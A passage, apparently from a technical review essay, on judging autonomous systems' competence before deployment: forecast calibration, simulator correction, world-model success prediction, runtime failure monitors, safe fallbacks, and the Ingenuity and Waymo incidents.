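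The simulation differs from real flight in some obvious ways. The simulated wind has a constant speed and direction across the whole mission area, so there are no gusts. The simulated battery drains in proportion to thrust, regardless of temperature, so an operator who entered −10 °C would get a forecast that ignored the effect of cold on the battery. Conlon and colleagues leave tests with live aircraft to future work.

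### Checking forecasts against results

An assessor can check a system's forecasts by drawing a *calibration curve*. The assessor collects many forecasts and their results, groups similar forecasts, and plots how often the system succeeded in each group. If only 60% of flights with forecasts near 80% succeed, that point falls below the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration, and the system is overconfident in that range.

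An assessor can also summarize the accuracy of the forecasts in a single number. Israelsen and colleagues suggest the Brier score, which is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Here is an invented record of five flights:

| Flight | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
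| 2 | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.8 | failure | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.6 | success | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.3 | failure | 0.09 |

The average is 0.182, and most of it comes from the failure on flight 3. Forecasting 0.6 for every flight, which matches the drone's actual success rate, would score 0.24, so the individual forecasts were more informative, though five flights are far too few to be sure. The score measures the quality of the forecasts, not of the drone, so a drone that always crashed and always forecast a 0% chance of success would get a perfect score of 0.

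A useful forecast is well calibrated and also separates likely successes from likely failures, which is called *discrimination*. Take the earlier drone that succeeds on 95% of calm days and 40% of windy ones, where nine days in ten are calm. Forecasting the overall rate of 89.5% every day would be perfectly calibrated, but an operator relying on that forecast would send the drone out on every windy day. Forecasts of 95% for calm days and 40% for windy ones are equally well calibrated, and they discriminate between the two, which improves the Brier score from 0.094 to 0.067.

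These checks need many real flights. If a system forecasts an 83% chance of success, an assessor needs about 220 flights with that forecast to measure the actual success rate to within five percentage points. The assessor can pool different forecasts to look for an overall bias, but this could hide forecasts that are too high in wind and too low in calm air. Simulated flights can't replace real ones, because they test only whether the forecasts match the simulator.

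Detailed logs may reveal a bad model sooner. Israelsen and colleagues propose recording the system's states and actions during real tasks and calculating how probable those records would be if its model were correct. A one-minute flight recorded every second provides 60 predictions to check instead of one success or failure. But the check requires data from a real task, so their doughnut truck couldn't run it before its first delivery on an unfamiliar road network.

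### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A few dozen real flights may be too few to measure the success rate precisely, but they can still show how far off the simulator is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, turn this idea into a method called SureSim:

1. Draw a large random sample of the situations the system will face, and simulate all of them.
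2. Choose some of those situations at random and also run them for real.
3. In each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is the correction.
4. Add the correction to the average of all the simulated scores.

As a formula:

estimated real performance = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

Suppose the operator simulates 760 drone flights and 88% succeed. The drone then flies 60 of them for real. The simulated and real results agree for 53 of the 60. In another five, only the simulated flight succeeded, and in the other two, only the real one did. The correction is (2 − 5)/60, or −5 percentage points, so the estimate falls to 83%, just below the threshold.

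By a standard approximation, the corrected estimate still has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 9.5 points for the 60 real flights alone. A million more simulations would hardly reduce it, because with only 60 pairs the correction by itself has a margin of more than 8 points. The operator has removed a bias but still can't be sure whether the drone is above or below 84%.

Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using about 120 objects and 60 pairs of trials at a time. To make the pairs match better, they used the same random seed in both trials and averaged the simulated results over slightly different starting positions. The savings depended on how well the simulated scores tracked the real ones:

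| What the arm did | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on others | 0.72 | more than 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, tested from four positions | 0.59 | more than 20% |
| Trained on seven objects, tested from three positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows describe the same controller and differ only in whether the tests include one difficult starting position. The simulator could apparently distinguish the difficult position from the easy ones, but couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions. So a simulator can look useful because it gets one obvious contrast right.

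The method's main value is that it gives a valid margin of error. This is guaranteed only if the real trials are a random sample of the situations the operator cares about, and the method corrects only the average error. If the simulator is accurate in calm air but ten points too optimistic in wind, and half the test flights are windy, the correction will be five points, which is wrong in both conditions. An operator who wants a forecast for a windy day needs paired simulated and real flights in wind.

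### World models that predict success rates

Building a physics simulator for every new setting takes a lot of work, so many researchers instead train world models that generate video of what would follow from a robot's actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a strong result for one of these, HF-WM. The test used six robot controllers, or *policies*, from a public comparison called RoboArena. Each policy had attempted the same 90 sessions on real robots, for a total of 540 attempts. HF-WM received the first image and the recorded actions from each attempt and generated a video of the rest. The language model GPT-5 then judged whether the video showed a success.

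The predicted success rates for the six policies correlated with the real ones at 0.983 and differed from them by an average of 2.41 points. An error of that size would matter only to an operator whose system was close to the threshold.

But HF-WM was given the actions each policy had chosen on the real robot, which nobody has before a launch. In a forecast, the policy would have to choose its actions from generated images, and one wrong image could lead to a different action and a different result. The test setting was also fairly similar to HF-WM's training data, which included recordings from DROID, a standard robot setup that RoboArena uses.

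A high correlation shows that better policies tend to get higher predictions. If a world model added 15 points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would be a perfect 1. A developer could still use the model to choose the best policy, but an operator would see a forecast of 90% for a system that succeeds 75% of the time. HF-WM's small average error rules out a bias that large in those 90 sessions. That error doesn't show how HF-WM would respond to changed conditions, which a forecast for a new place depends on.

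*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven other world models in this way. It looked for pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's success rate drops, for example because someone has moved a basket, and checked whether each world model predicted the drop. On a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change. This figure is probably less striking than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with a drop, which leaves more room to understate a change than to overstate it. Such an error would still mislead an operator. Suppose the drone's true success rate is 95% in a 5 m/s wind and 56% at 7 m/s, but a world model predicts 94% and 80%. An operator who checked the model only at 5 m/s would think it excellent and could wrongly trust its forecast at 7 m/s.

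World models also tend to overestimate success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared several with real robots and found frequent overestimates. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton, while the generated video showed a clean lift. The bias can be largest for the weakest systems. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a conventional simulator as its reference, the line fitted to the baseline predictions gives about 18% when the true success rate is 10%, but 91% when it is 90%. A new training method reduced the average error from 12.92 points to 7.08, which is still more than enough to reverse a decision near the threshold.

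World models probably rate many failures as successes because most of their training recordings show robots succeeding. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *World Models Dream of Success* by adding failures to the training data. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. A released world model had rated about 80% of 484 such failures as successes. After further training on the altered runs, four versions of the model rated between 30% and 43% of the failures as successes. In tests with a physical arm, which included only 30 failures, the share fell from 90% to between 33% and 40%.

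The extra training also raised the share of real successes that the model rated as failures, from 31% to 38% in the simulated test. On another group of tasks, the models rated fewer than 3% of failures as successes, but only because they rated nearly everything as a failure. Those models would look excellent in a check that included only failed attempts, so an assessor has to test forecasts on successes too.

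### Robots and software agents that estimate their own chances

A large language model can state a probability of success without simulating anything, and some newer robots use language models to plan their work. Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026), in *iAm.md*, give such a robot a plain-text description of its own body, sensors and software. Before acting, a language-model agent compares the request with this description and with live data from the robot. If it finds no evidence that the robot can do the task, it reports that the task is blocked. The description also lists unknowns, such as whether the robot is still holding an object, which none of its sensors can confirm.

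Guarino and colleagues didn't measure how often these self-assessments were right, only whether the description helped an agent write a program for a simulated robot to pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. The agent produced a working program in 50.4 minutes with the description, and had not succeeded after 110 minutes without it. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison. The description can also establish that the robot has a gripper without establishing how often the gripper works, and six of the agent's ten attempts to grasp the can failed even with the description.

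A direct test is to record a system's forecast before every attempt and compare it with the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with software agents based on three language models, which newer versions have since replaced. Before starting each of 100 difficult programming tasks, the agents could read the code but not run it. Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on only 22% of the tasks.

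Discrimination was also poor. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the three models had given the success the higher estimate between 53% and 64% of the time, compared with half the time for a useless forecaster. An assessor can use past results to correct the general level of such estimates, which is called *recalibration*. For GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of finished work, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 points to 1. But recalibration doesn't help to identify which tasks will fail, because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. By contrast, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents' stated confidence as useful for ranking, but warns against treating it as a probability without recalibration.

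Newer results are better but still not good enough for a deployment decision. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026), three models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks. The large model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its chances by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

On the easier set, GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8% of the time, and its forecasts of its own success had a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who knew only that average and forecast 72.8% for every task would have done slightly better, scoring 0.728 × 0.272, or about 0.198. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

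Even when the simulator is flawed, rollouts have an advantage over a bare estimate of 88%, which gives an assessor nothing to examine. If the assessor finds that the drone's rollout forecasts are too high in wind, they can examine the wind model and the battery formula and perhaps fix them.

### Who should run the assessment

Asking a second AI system for its opinion adds only limited evidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models before programming tasks whether to expect success, the models agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models were also overconfident when they judged each other's finished work. Telling them to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points.

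Wan and colleagues find a similar trade-off across methods of judging robots. Signals that a system computes about itself are the easiest to obtain, but they describe the system's model and reflect its performance only indirectly. People who watch a real attempt can judge performance more directly, but their time is expensive.

The drone's software should therefore compute the forecast on the day, because it has the current plan and battery level and can finish within about a minute. Someone other than the developer should check how accurate such forecasts have been, for the same reasons that favor independent testers in an acceptance test. Suppose the developer's records show 44 successes in 50 flights, or 88%, but leave out six flights that the supervisor cut short because of wind. With those flights included, the drone succeeded in 44 of 56, or 79%.

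An outside assessor needs considerable access to catch problems like this:

- the exact software release, including the planner, since without it the assessor can fly the drone but can't reproduce its rollouts
- the simulator and its settings, to look for missing effects such as gusts
- every forecast, saved before the flight, and the result of every attempt, including those that someone cut short
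- the flight logs, to compare the model's predictions with what happened second by second
- the right to choose some of the test conditions, so that the developer can't limit the tests to easy ones

Running the developer's simulator again doesn't make an assessment independent, because the model errors will be the same. A second simulator helps only if it is built on different assumptions. If both are built on the assumption of a steady wind, their results may match and still be wrong.

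The assessor also has to prevent the forecasts from affecting the results. Israelsen and colleagues report that DARPA, in its program on competency-aware systems, wanted to validate self-assessments on systems that did not use them to improve their performance. If the drone turned back whenever it forecast a poor outcome, the assessor could not find out whether those flights would have failed.

An operator with a good record of a system's past forecasts and their outcomes can adjust for known errors. If forecasts in similar wind were five points too high on average, the operator can require a forecast of 89% instead of 84%. Without a record in similar conditions, nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. A low forecast then deserves more weight than a high one because learned world models tend to be too optimistic, though a physics simulator could be wrong in either direction. If the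 drone forecasts a 20% chance of success in a wind it has never flown in, the operator has a fairly good reason to keep it on the ground. If it forecasts 90%, the sensible next step is a test flight over an empty field.

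## What evidence can cover off-nominal conditions

How much an operator can learn about off-nominal conditions before launch depends on whether anyone foresaw them and how well anyone can model them. A test flight over an empty field can show how the drone copes with a strong wind that the operator expects, but not how it would cope with a condition nobody thought to test.

### Three kinds of off-nominal condition

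Some conditions are *foreseen and modeled*. The steady 7.07 m/s wind in the drone study is one, since a weather forecast can predict it and the simulator includes it. Others are *foreseen but poorly modeled*, such as gusts and the effect of cold on the battery, which that simulator left out. The rest are *unforeseen*, such as a cable that somebody strung across the mission area last night. Tests, forecasts and boundary checks reveal different things about each:

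| Condition | Test | Forecast | Boundary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and modeled (steady wind) | The success rate at the wind speeds tested | The chance of success in today's wind, if someone has checked the simulator against real flights | Whether the wind is within the limit, but not what happens beyond it |
| Foreseen but poorly modeled (gusts, cold) | The success rate, if testers can find or create the condition | Very little, because the simulator leaves out the effect | Whether the condition is outside the record, if the operator can measure it |
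| Unforeseen (a new cable) | How the drone reacts to other surprises | Nothing about the cable | Nothing, unless something looks unfamiliar before launch |

A condition's category can change as people learn more about it. Testers who measure how gusts affect the drone can add gusts to the simulator, and after one drone hits a cable, the next operator can look for cables. The category also depends on who is deciding, since a designer may know about a weakness that an operator with ten days of training has never heard of.

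### Searching for failures before launch

Testers who know which conditions might cause trouble still have to choose which combinations to try. *Boundary search* concentrates tests on conditions where the results change quickly, because spreading them evenly would waste many on conditions where the system almost always succeeds or almost always fails. In the Department of Defense guidebook's version, software runs a model of the system many times and looks for steep changes and outliers in the results. Testers then check those regions with real trials. If the drone's simulated success rate hardly changes below 5 m/s but falls from 95% to 56% between 5 and 7 m/s, most of the real flights should test the range from 5 to 7 m/s.

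ROBOGATE, the factory-robot gate described earlier, includes a search of this kind. Kim carried it out in four steps:

1. Run 20,000 simulated attempts, half with each of two robot arms, spread evenly over factors such as friction, weight and the number of obstacles.
2. Divide the range of each continuous factor into ten parts, and find the parts where the arm succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time.
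3. Run 10,000 more attempts within those ranges with one of the arms, including extra attempts with heavy, slippery objects.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the risk of failure from the conditions.

The second round produced a more informative mix of successes and failures, with a success rate of 63.9% compared with 33.3% for the same arm in the first round. But this improved the predictions only slightly. The chance that the formula would give a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success rose from 75.4% to 78.0%, and some of that gain may come from having twice as much data on that arm.

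Kim also fitted a simpler formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time, where *m* is the object's mass in kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419*m*)/(3.691 − 1.400*m*)

The required friction is about 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for 1 kg, but the formula gives that value for about 0.64 kg. At a friction of 0.62, the fitted model gives a 1 kg object only a 39% chance of success.) Weight and slipperiness together are worse than their separate effects would suggest, which supports the earlier concern that separate limits hide untested combinations.

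A boundary set at a 50% chance of success is too lenient for most operators. Kim suggests limiting this arm to objects with a friction above 0.49, the overall point at which it succeeds half the time. For the operator who needs an 84% chance, the minimum friction in the same fitted model is 0.89 for a 0.1 kg object and 1.55 for a 1 kg object. The second value is higher than any Kim tried. These boundaries apply only to the simulator, and Kim plans 500 attempts with a real arm to see how well they transfer.

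*Adversarial testing* looks for the conditions that do the most harm. Testers, sometimes using AI, simulate an opponent that probes the system for weaknesses and changes its attacks as the testers learn more. They might jam the drone's GPS or place a decoy beside a real target. The method is also useful without an enemy. For example, a program can search for the timing and direction of gusts most likely to bring the drone down. The guidebook's main caution is that the simulated opponent may not behave like a real one.

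*Failure-path testing* starts with a fault and follows its consequences. Testers feed the system invalid data, cut its network connection or use up its memory, then check whether it recovers, loses some functions or fails completely. Suppose they cut a drone's radio link when it is far downwind of its launch point. The software turns the drone back, the headwind slows it, and the battery runs out on the way. The radio, the return function and the battery might each have passed their own tests. Testers can automate many of these checks and repeat them after every software update, but a complex system has too many failure paths for anyone to map them all.

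These searches are much better at finding failures than at estimating how often they will happen. If testers find 40 crashes in 1,000 simulated flights chosen for their difficulty, the crash rate on ordinary flights could be far below 4%. The results can help them fix the drone or set a wind limit, but they don't supply the probability *p* in the deployment rule.

### Estimating how often surprises happen

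Nobody can test for a particular unforeseen condition, but flight records can help an operator estimate how often surprises occur. A method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If 200 flights included four kinds of trouble that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind on the next flight is about 4/200, or 2%. This method works only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and it doesn't estimate how harmful the surprise will be.

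According to the guidebook, testing should continue after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are rare. Kim suggests tracking the success rate over the last 100 cycles and issuing a warning if it drops by 5%. For a robot that normally succeeds 92% of the time, that rate has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from chance alone, so some warnings would be false.

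### Reassessing during a mission

If surprises are unavoidable, the decision to launch depends partly on what the system can do when one occurs. In their 2024 paper on reassessment, Conlon and colleagues had a ground robot compare its progress with its own predictions and update its forecast when the two disagreed. The method, *event-triggered reassessment*, works as follows:

1. Before the task, the software simulates the whole task ten times, calculates a GOA score and saves the predicted position for each moment.
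2. Once a second during the task, it compares the robot's actual position with the prediction and calculates a *surprise index*. This is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed, so 1 means entirely expected and 0 means extremely surprising.
3. If the index for any monitored quantity falls below a threshold, the software runs ten new simulations from the current position, including any obstacles the robot has detected since it started. It then reports a new GOA score and saves the new predictions.
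4. Otherwise, the robot continues with the old forecast.

Suppose the software predicts that the robot will be 20 m along its route, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1 m. The index is 0.32 if the robot is at 19 m and about 0.01 if it is at 17.5 m. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second position would trigger a reassessment.

Conlon and colleagues ran 20 simulated and 20 live trials in each of three conditions. The real robot drove over sandbags that its simulator included, drove over sandbags that it did not, or met a cardboard box that unexpectedly blocked its path. In both simulated and live trials, the index was significantly lower in the two unexpected conditions. The sandbags were just as hard to cross when the simulator included them, so the index measured unfamiliarity rather than difficulty.

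Choosing the threshold means trading accuracy against computing time. In another simulated experiment, the robot met a rough patch and then a wall, neither of which was in its simulator at the start. Conlon and colleagues tried seven thresholds, from 0 (never reassess) to 1 (reassess at practically every check). Higher thresholds kept the scores closer to those from constant reassessment (a correlation of −0.75 between threshold and error) but increased the share of time spent computing (a correlation of 0.86). A check took 0.003 seconds on average and a reassessment took 46.17 seconds, so reassessing every second of a one-minute drive would take about 46 minutes. They found that a threshold close to zero was a good compromise.

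"Accuracy" here means agreement with more frequent runs of the same simulator, not with how often the robot really succeeded. The surprises in the live trials were also easier to understand than they might be elsewhere, because printed markers identified the obstacles for the camera and the simulator could already represent a box. If the robot met something its simulator couldn't represent, the index might still fall, but the new forecast would be unreliable. An operator should therefore give the surprise more weight than the new score.

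What the software monitors also matters. The robot's index depended only on its position, so the index fell only after the robot had stopped in front of the box and lagged behind its predictions, even though the camera had already detected the box. In an earlier simulated study, Conlon and colleagues monitored the number of craters and dust zones in the robot's view, which let the robot choose a new destination before reaching them. In 100 deliveries per condition, reassessment made no significant difference when the obstacles were stationary, but when they moved, it led to significantly more deliveries than a single forecast at the start.

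A ground robot can usually wait for a reassessment. In the live trials, the robot stopped whenever something blocked its path, and the 60-second limit didn't include computing time. A fixed-wing drone can't stop, and a 46-second reassessment would take up about three quarters of its one-minute mission. If it circled without correcting for a 7.07 m/s wind, it would drift about 325 m in that time while using up its battery. Its operator needs to decide before launch what it should do after a surprise. The operator could simulate a few likely problems on the ground and save the forecasts, or use only the fast check and send the drone home if the index falls too low.

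### Warning signs in learned policies

The surprise index requires a model that predicts what should happen next. Many robots now run on policies learned from human demonstrations, without such a model. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a method for these policies that checks for two warning signs of failure.

One sign of off-nominal conditions is unfamiliar input. To detect it, a second neural network learns to copy the output of a network with random settings, using data from successful runs. The copy is accurate for familiar scenes but tends to be poor for unfamiliar ones, so the mismatch shows how unusual a scene is. The other sign is indecision. The policy generates many possible next movements for the same scene, and the software groups them and measures their spread as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where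 *p* is the share of movements in each group. If half of eight movements go left around an obstacle and half go right, the entropy is 1, because the policy has two clear options. If all eight go to different places, the entropy is 3.

FIPER predicts failure only if both signs remain high over a short period. It needs no examples of failure, since the researchers set the alarm levels using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, with these average results:

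| When the alarm sounds | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs are high, sensitive levels | 91% | 65% |
| Both signs are high, stricter levels | 72% | 84% |
| Either sign is high, sensitive levels | 100% | 5% |

With the sensitive levels and both signs required, the alarm came on average 30% of the way through the maximum time allowed, which may leave time to intervene. The stricter levels come with a mathematical limit on false alarms, but only for runs in familiar conditions. No similar guarantee covers missed failures, because the researchers used no failures to set the levels.

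The simulated tasks also show how much performance can fall when conditions change:

| Task | What changed | Success in familiar conditions | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks into matching boxes | Block sizes and box positions | 89% | 57% |
| Stacking blocks | Block sizes and target position | 60% | 36% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into place | Size and shape of the object | 40% | 29% |

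An operator who refused to run the sorting task in the changed conditions would avoid 43 failures per 100 attempts but lose 57 successes. A monitor with FIPER's average detection rates would catch 39 of the 43 failures and needlessly stop 20 of the successes. About 90% of the remaining runs would succeed. These estimates are probably too optimistic for sorting, where FIPER's two detection rates averaged only 66%, compared with 78% across all five tasks.

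*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also predicts failures without training on examples of them, using inconsistent behavior and stalled progress as warning signs.

### Handing control to a simpler system

A warning is useful only if someone or something can respond to it. *Runtime assurance* surrounds the autonomous system with simpler, predictable software that monitors it and takes over if it approaches a safety limit. The backup might land the drone, fly it home or stop a ground robot. According to the Department of Defense, this works with any algorithm that can connect to the monitor, including a neural network that nobody fully understands. A reliable backup also lets testers try riskier maneuvers.

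The difficulty is deciding when the backup should take over. Suppose the drone flies at 12 m/s relative to the air and is 600 m downwind of its landing site. In calm air, it needs 50 seconds to get back. Against a 7 m/s headwind, it covers only 5 m/s over the ground and needs 120 seconds. If the designers set the battery limit for calm air, the backup will take over too late in that headwind, even if its software works perfectly. A real safety limit may also depend on altitude, temperature and nearby obstacles. According to the guidebook, defining such a limit and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The monitor and backup also need their own testing.

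### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars on January 18, 2024, during its 72nd flight. It was planned to make five flights in 30 days but flew for almost three years, according to EarthSky's *NASA reports on Ingenuity Mars helicopter accident*. Its navigation system used a downward-facing camera to track features on the ground. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*, JPL engineers designed the system for flat, pebbly ground, but the last flight was over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. The engineers considered several explanations possible and thought the most likely was that the camera had too few features to track. SpaceNews reports that steep local slopes may have contributed.

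Passing a test designed for the original mission would have shown little about flying over sand ripples. A forecast could have revealed the danger only if the simulator included the effect on navigation of ground with few visual features. If the simulator gave the helicopter its correct position, the forecast would have been too optimistic. A boundary check was more promising, because someone could have compared images of the area with the terrain the helicopter was designed for. Tests of a similar camera over smooth sand on Earth could then have given some idea of the risk. The problem was therefore foreseeable, though perhaps hard to model.

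The crash doesn't show that the flight was a bad decision. A strict rule to stay over flat, pebbly ground might have ended Ingenuity's mission much earlier. By flight 72 the helicopter had far exceeded its original goals, so losing it probably mattered less than it would have on the first flight, and a riskier flight was therefore easier to justify.

A full reassessment in the air would have been too slow. IFLScience's *First Ever Aircraft Accident Investigation On Another Planet Carried Out By NASA* reports that the descent started 19 seconds into the flight and the helicopter was on the ground 13 seconds later. One reassessment took Conlon and colleagues' computer 46 seconds, longer than the entire 32-second flight. A faster check might have detected the problem, but a helicopter's usual fallback is to land, and landing required good navigation.

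### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says nearly a third of the city lost power. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes several of the company's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

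Waymo's designers had planned for dark traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops but occasionally request a confirmation check from human support staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. But so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. The news site Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

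One car tested at one dark signal would probably have passed. The 7,000 crossings support that, although they don't give a success rate because the figure leaves out the crossings that went badly. The problem appeared only when many cars needed help at the same time. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars normally send 10 requests a minute, no car waits long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes.

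These numbers are invented, but Waymo could have made the same calculation with its own, or rehearsed a surge of requests without driving any cars. Waymo said the outage exposed limits in procedures it had designed during its early deployment, according to IoT Insider. Evidence from a small fleet may no longer apply to a large one, even if every car is the same. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. Coordinating those moves is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

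Waymo planned an update to help its cars cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but the cars would rely more on the software's own judgment, which also needs evidence. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites the engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so good performance in the next power cut would be only part of that proof.

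### Whether a safe fallback can replace evidence of competence

A safe fallback may let the operator deploy the drone without knowing how likely the mission is to succeed. If the drone can always return safely, the worst outcome is a wasted flight. The fallback is also simpler than the mission and should be easier to test.

The deployment rule can show how far this argument goes. As before, *p* is the probability of success without a monitor, *B* the benefit of success and *L* the loss from failure. Let *d* be the share of failures that the monitor catches in time and *f* the share of would-be successes that it interrupts by mistake. Let *s* be the chance that the fallback works, and *C* the cost of a mission that ends safely but early. The average value of a launch is then:

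*p*(1 − *f*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − [*pf* + (1 − *p*)*d*] × [*sC* + (1 − *s*)*L*]

The first term covers successful missions, the second covers failures that the monitor misses, and the third covers every use of the fallback. With *B* = 10, *L* = 40, an alternative worth 2 and *C* = 1, these are the lowest values of *p* that justify a launch:

| Monitor | Fallback | Least probability of success |
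|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.84 |
| Perfect | Always works | 0.27 |
| Catches 91% of failures, interrupts 35% of successes | Always works | 0.61 |
| Catches 91% of failures, interrupts 35% of successes | Works 90% of the time | 0.78 |
| Catches 91% of failures, interrupts 35% of successes | Works 80% of the time | 0.91 |

A good fallback makes a much riskier mission worthwhile, but even a perfect one doesn't reduce the required probability of success to zero. If the fallback works only 80% of the time, the operator needs a better drone than with no fallback, because false alarms turn some flights that would have succeeded into crashes.

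The operator therefore still needs evidence, but some of it can be about the fallback instead of the mission. By the zero-failure rule, 29 successful returns in a row would show with 95% confidence that the fallback works at least 90% of the time. Those returns have to take place in conditions like the ones that would trigger the fallback, such as a low battery and a headwind.

In both incidents, the fallback depended on something the off-nominal condition had already weakened. Ingenuity needed its navigation system to land, and Waymo's cars needed prompt answers from overloaded staff. Stopping may be safe for one car but not for many cars across a city, since stopped cars can block a fire engine.

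Switching to the fallback can be dangerous too. The Department of Defense describes a safety analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required safety reviews, but a team of experts found 50 more safety-critical issues before the flight tests, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handoffs between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the maneuver meant to make the transition safe might not have been safe.

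Even a fallback that never fails doesn't make a system competent at its task. A drone that returns home at the first gust will survive almost any windy day, but it won't reach any of its targets. That may be acceptable on a routine survey, where the operator can try again tomorrow. If the drone is looking for an injured person, an early return could do far more harm than losing the drone, so the operator needs to know the drone's chance of completing the search.

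## Whether competency reports improve operators' decisions

Even an accurate forecast improves a launch decision only if the operator understands and acts on it. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) divides the process into four stages: the robot assesses itself, the robot communicates the result, the person forms an idea of what the robot can do, and the robot estimates what the person intends and believes. The person can form the wrong idea even when the robot's self-assessment is accurate. For example, a drone could correctly calculate a 56% chance of success and report it as "fair", and the operator could take that to mean that conditions are fine.

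Supporters expect reports to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by bringing operators' expectations closer to what the system can do. But a confident report could also lead operators to launch when they would otherwise have been cautious. Conlon and colleagues argue that forecasts like those in the drone study can help people make informed decisions, but no supervisors took part in that study, so the evidence must come from other experiments.

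### Accepting or rejecting a delivery

The experiment closest to a launch decision used the doughnut truck and was part of Brett Israelsen's doctoral research. Israelsen and colleagues report that 255 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, acted as supervisors. Each saw randomly generated maps with different starting points for the truck and the motorcycle gang, and decided whether to authorize or cancel each delivery. Some supervisors received a phrase describing the likely outcome, some received a phrase describing the quality of the truck's planning, some received both, and a control group received neither.

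The payments resembled the deployment rule. Supervisors earned money for each delivery they approved that succeeded, paid a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck, and paid a light one for canceling. Those who received both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. They also reported slightly more trust in the truck. Israelsen and colleagues find the small increase reassuring, because the deliveries were difficult and a large increase might have meant that people trusted the truck more merely because they had reports.

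They don't report how much better the supervisors did, and the number of completed deliveries is an incomplete measure of how well they decided. Suppose that six of ten deliveries would succeed. A supervisor who approves all ten completes six, while one who approves only five of those six completes five. With the values used earlier (*B* = 10, *L* = 40 and *A* = 2), the first supervisor scores −100 and the second scores 60. The heavy penalty should have discouraged people from approving everything, but the number of captures would be better evidence of good decisions.

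Trust ratings can't replace that evidence. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) asked 400 people online whether they would let a simulated drone do various tasks on its own. They also rated statements about it, such as that it was excellent at finding targets in all weather. Their views of its capability and intentions correlated strongly with their trust in it, but overall trust alone didn't determine whether they handed over a task. A report could therefore raise trust without changing decisions, or the reverse.

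### Driving around craters

In 2022, Conlon and colleagues tested reports with 155 people from the same website. Each had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, using a map that showed only the robot's surroundings and the places it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. When the robot was driving itself, debris could send it into a neighboring square. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the task, and could change their minds at any time.

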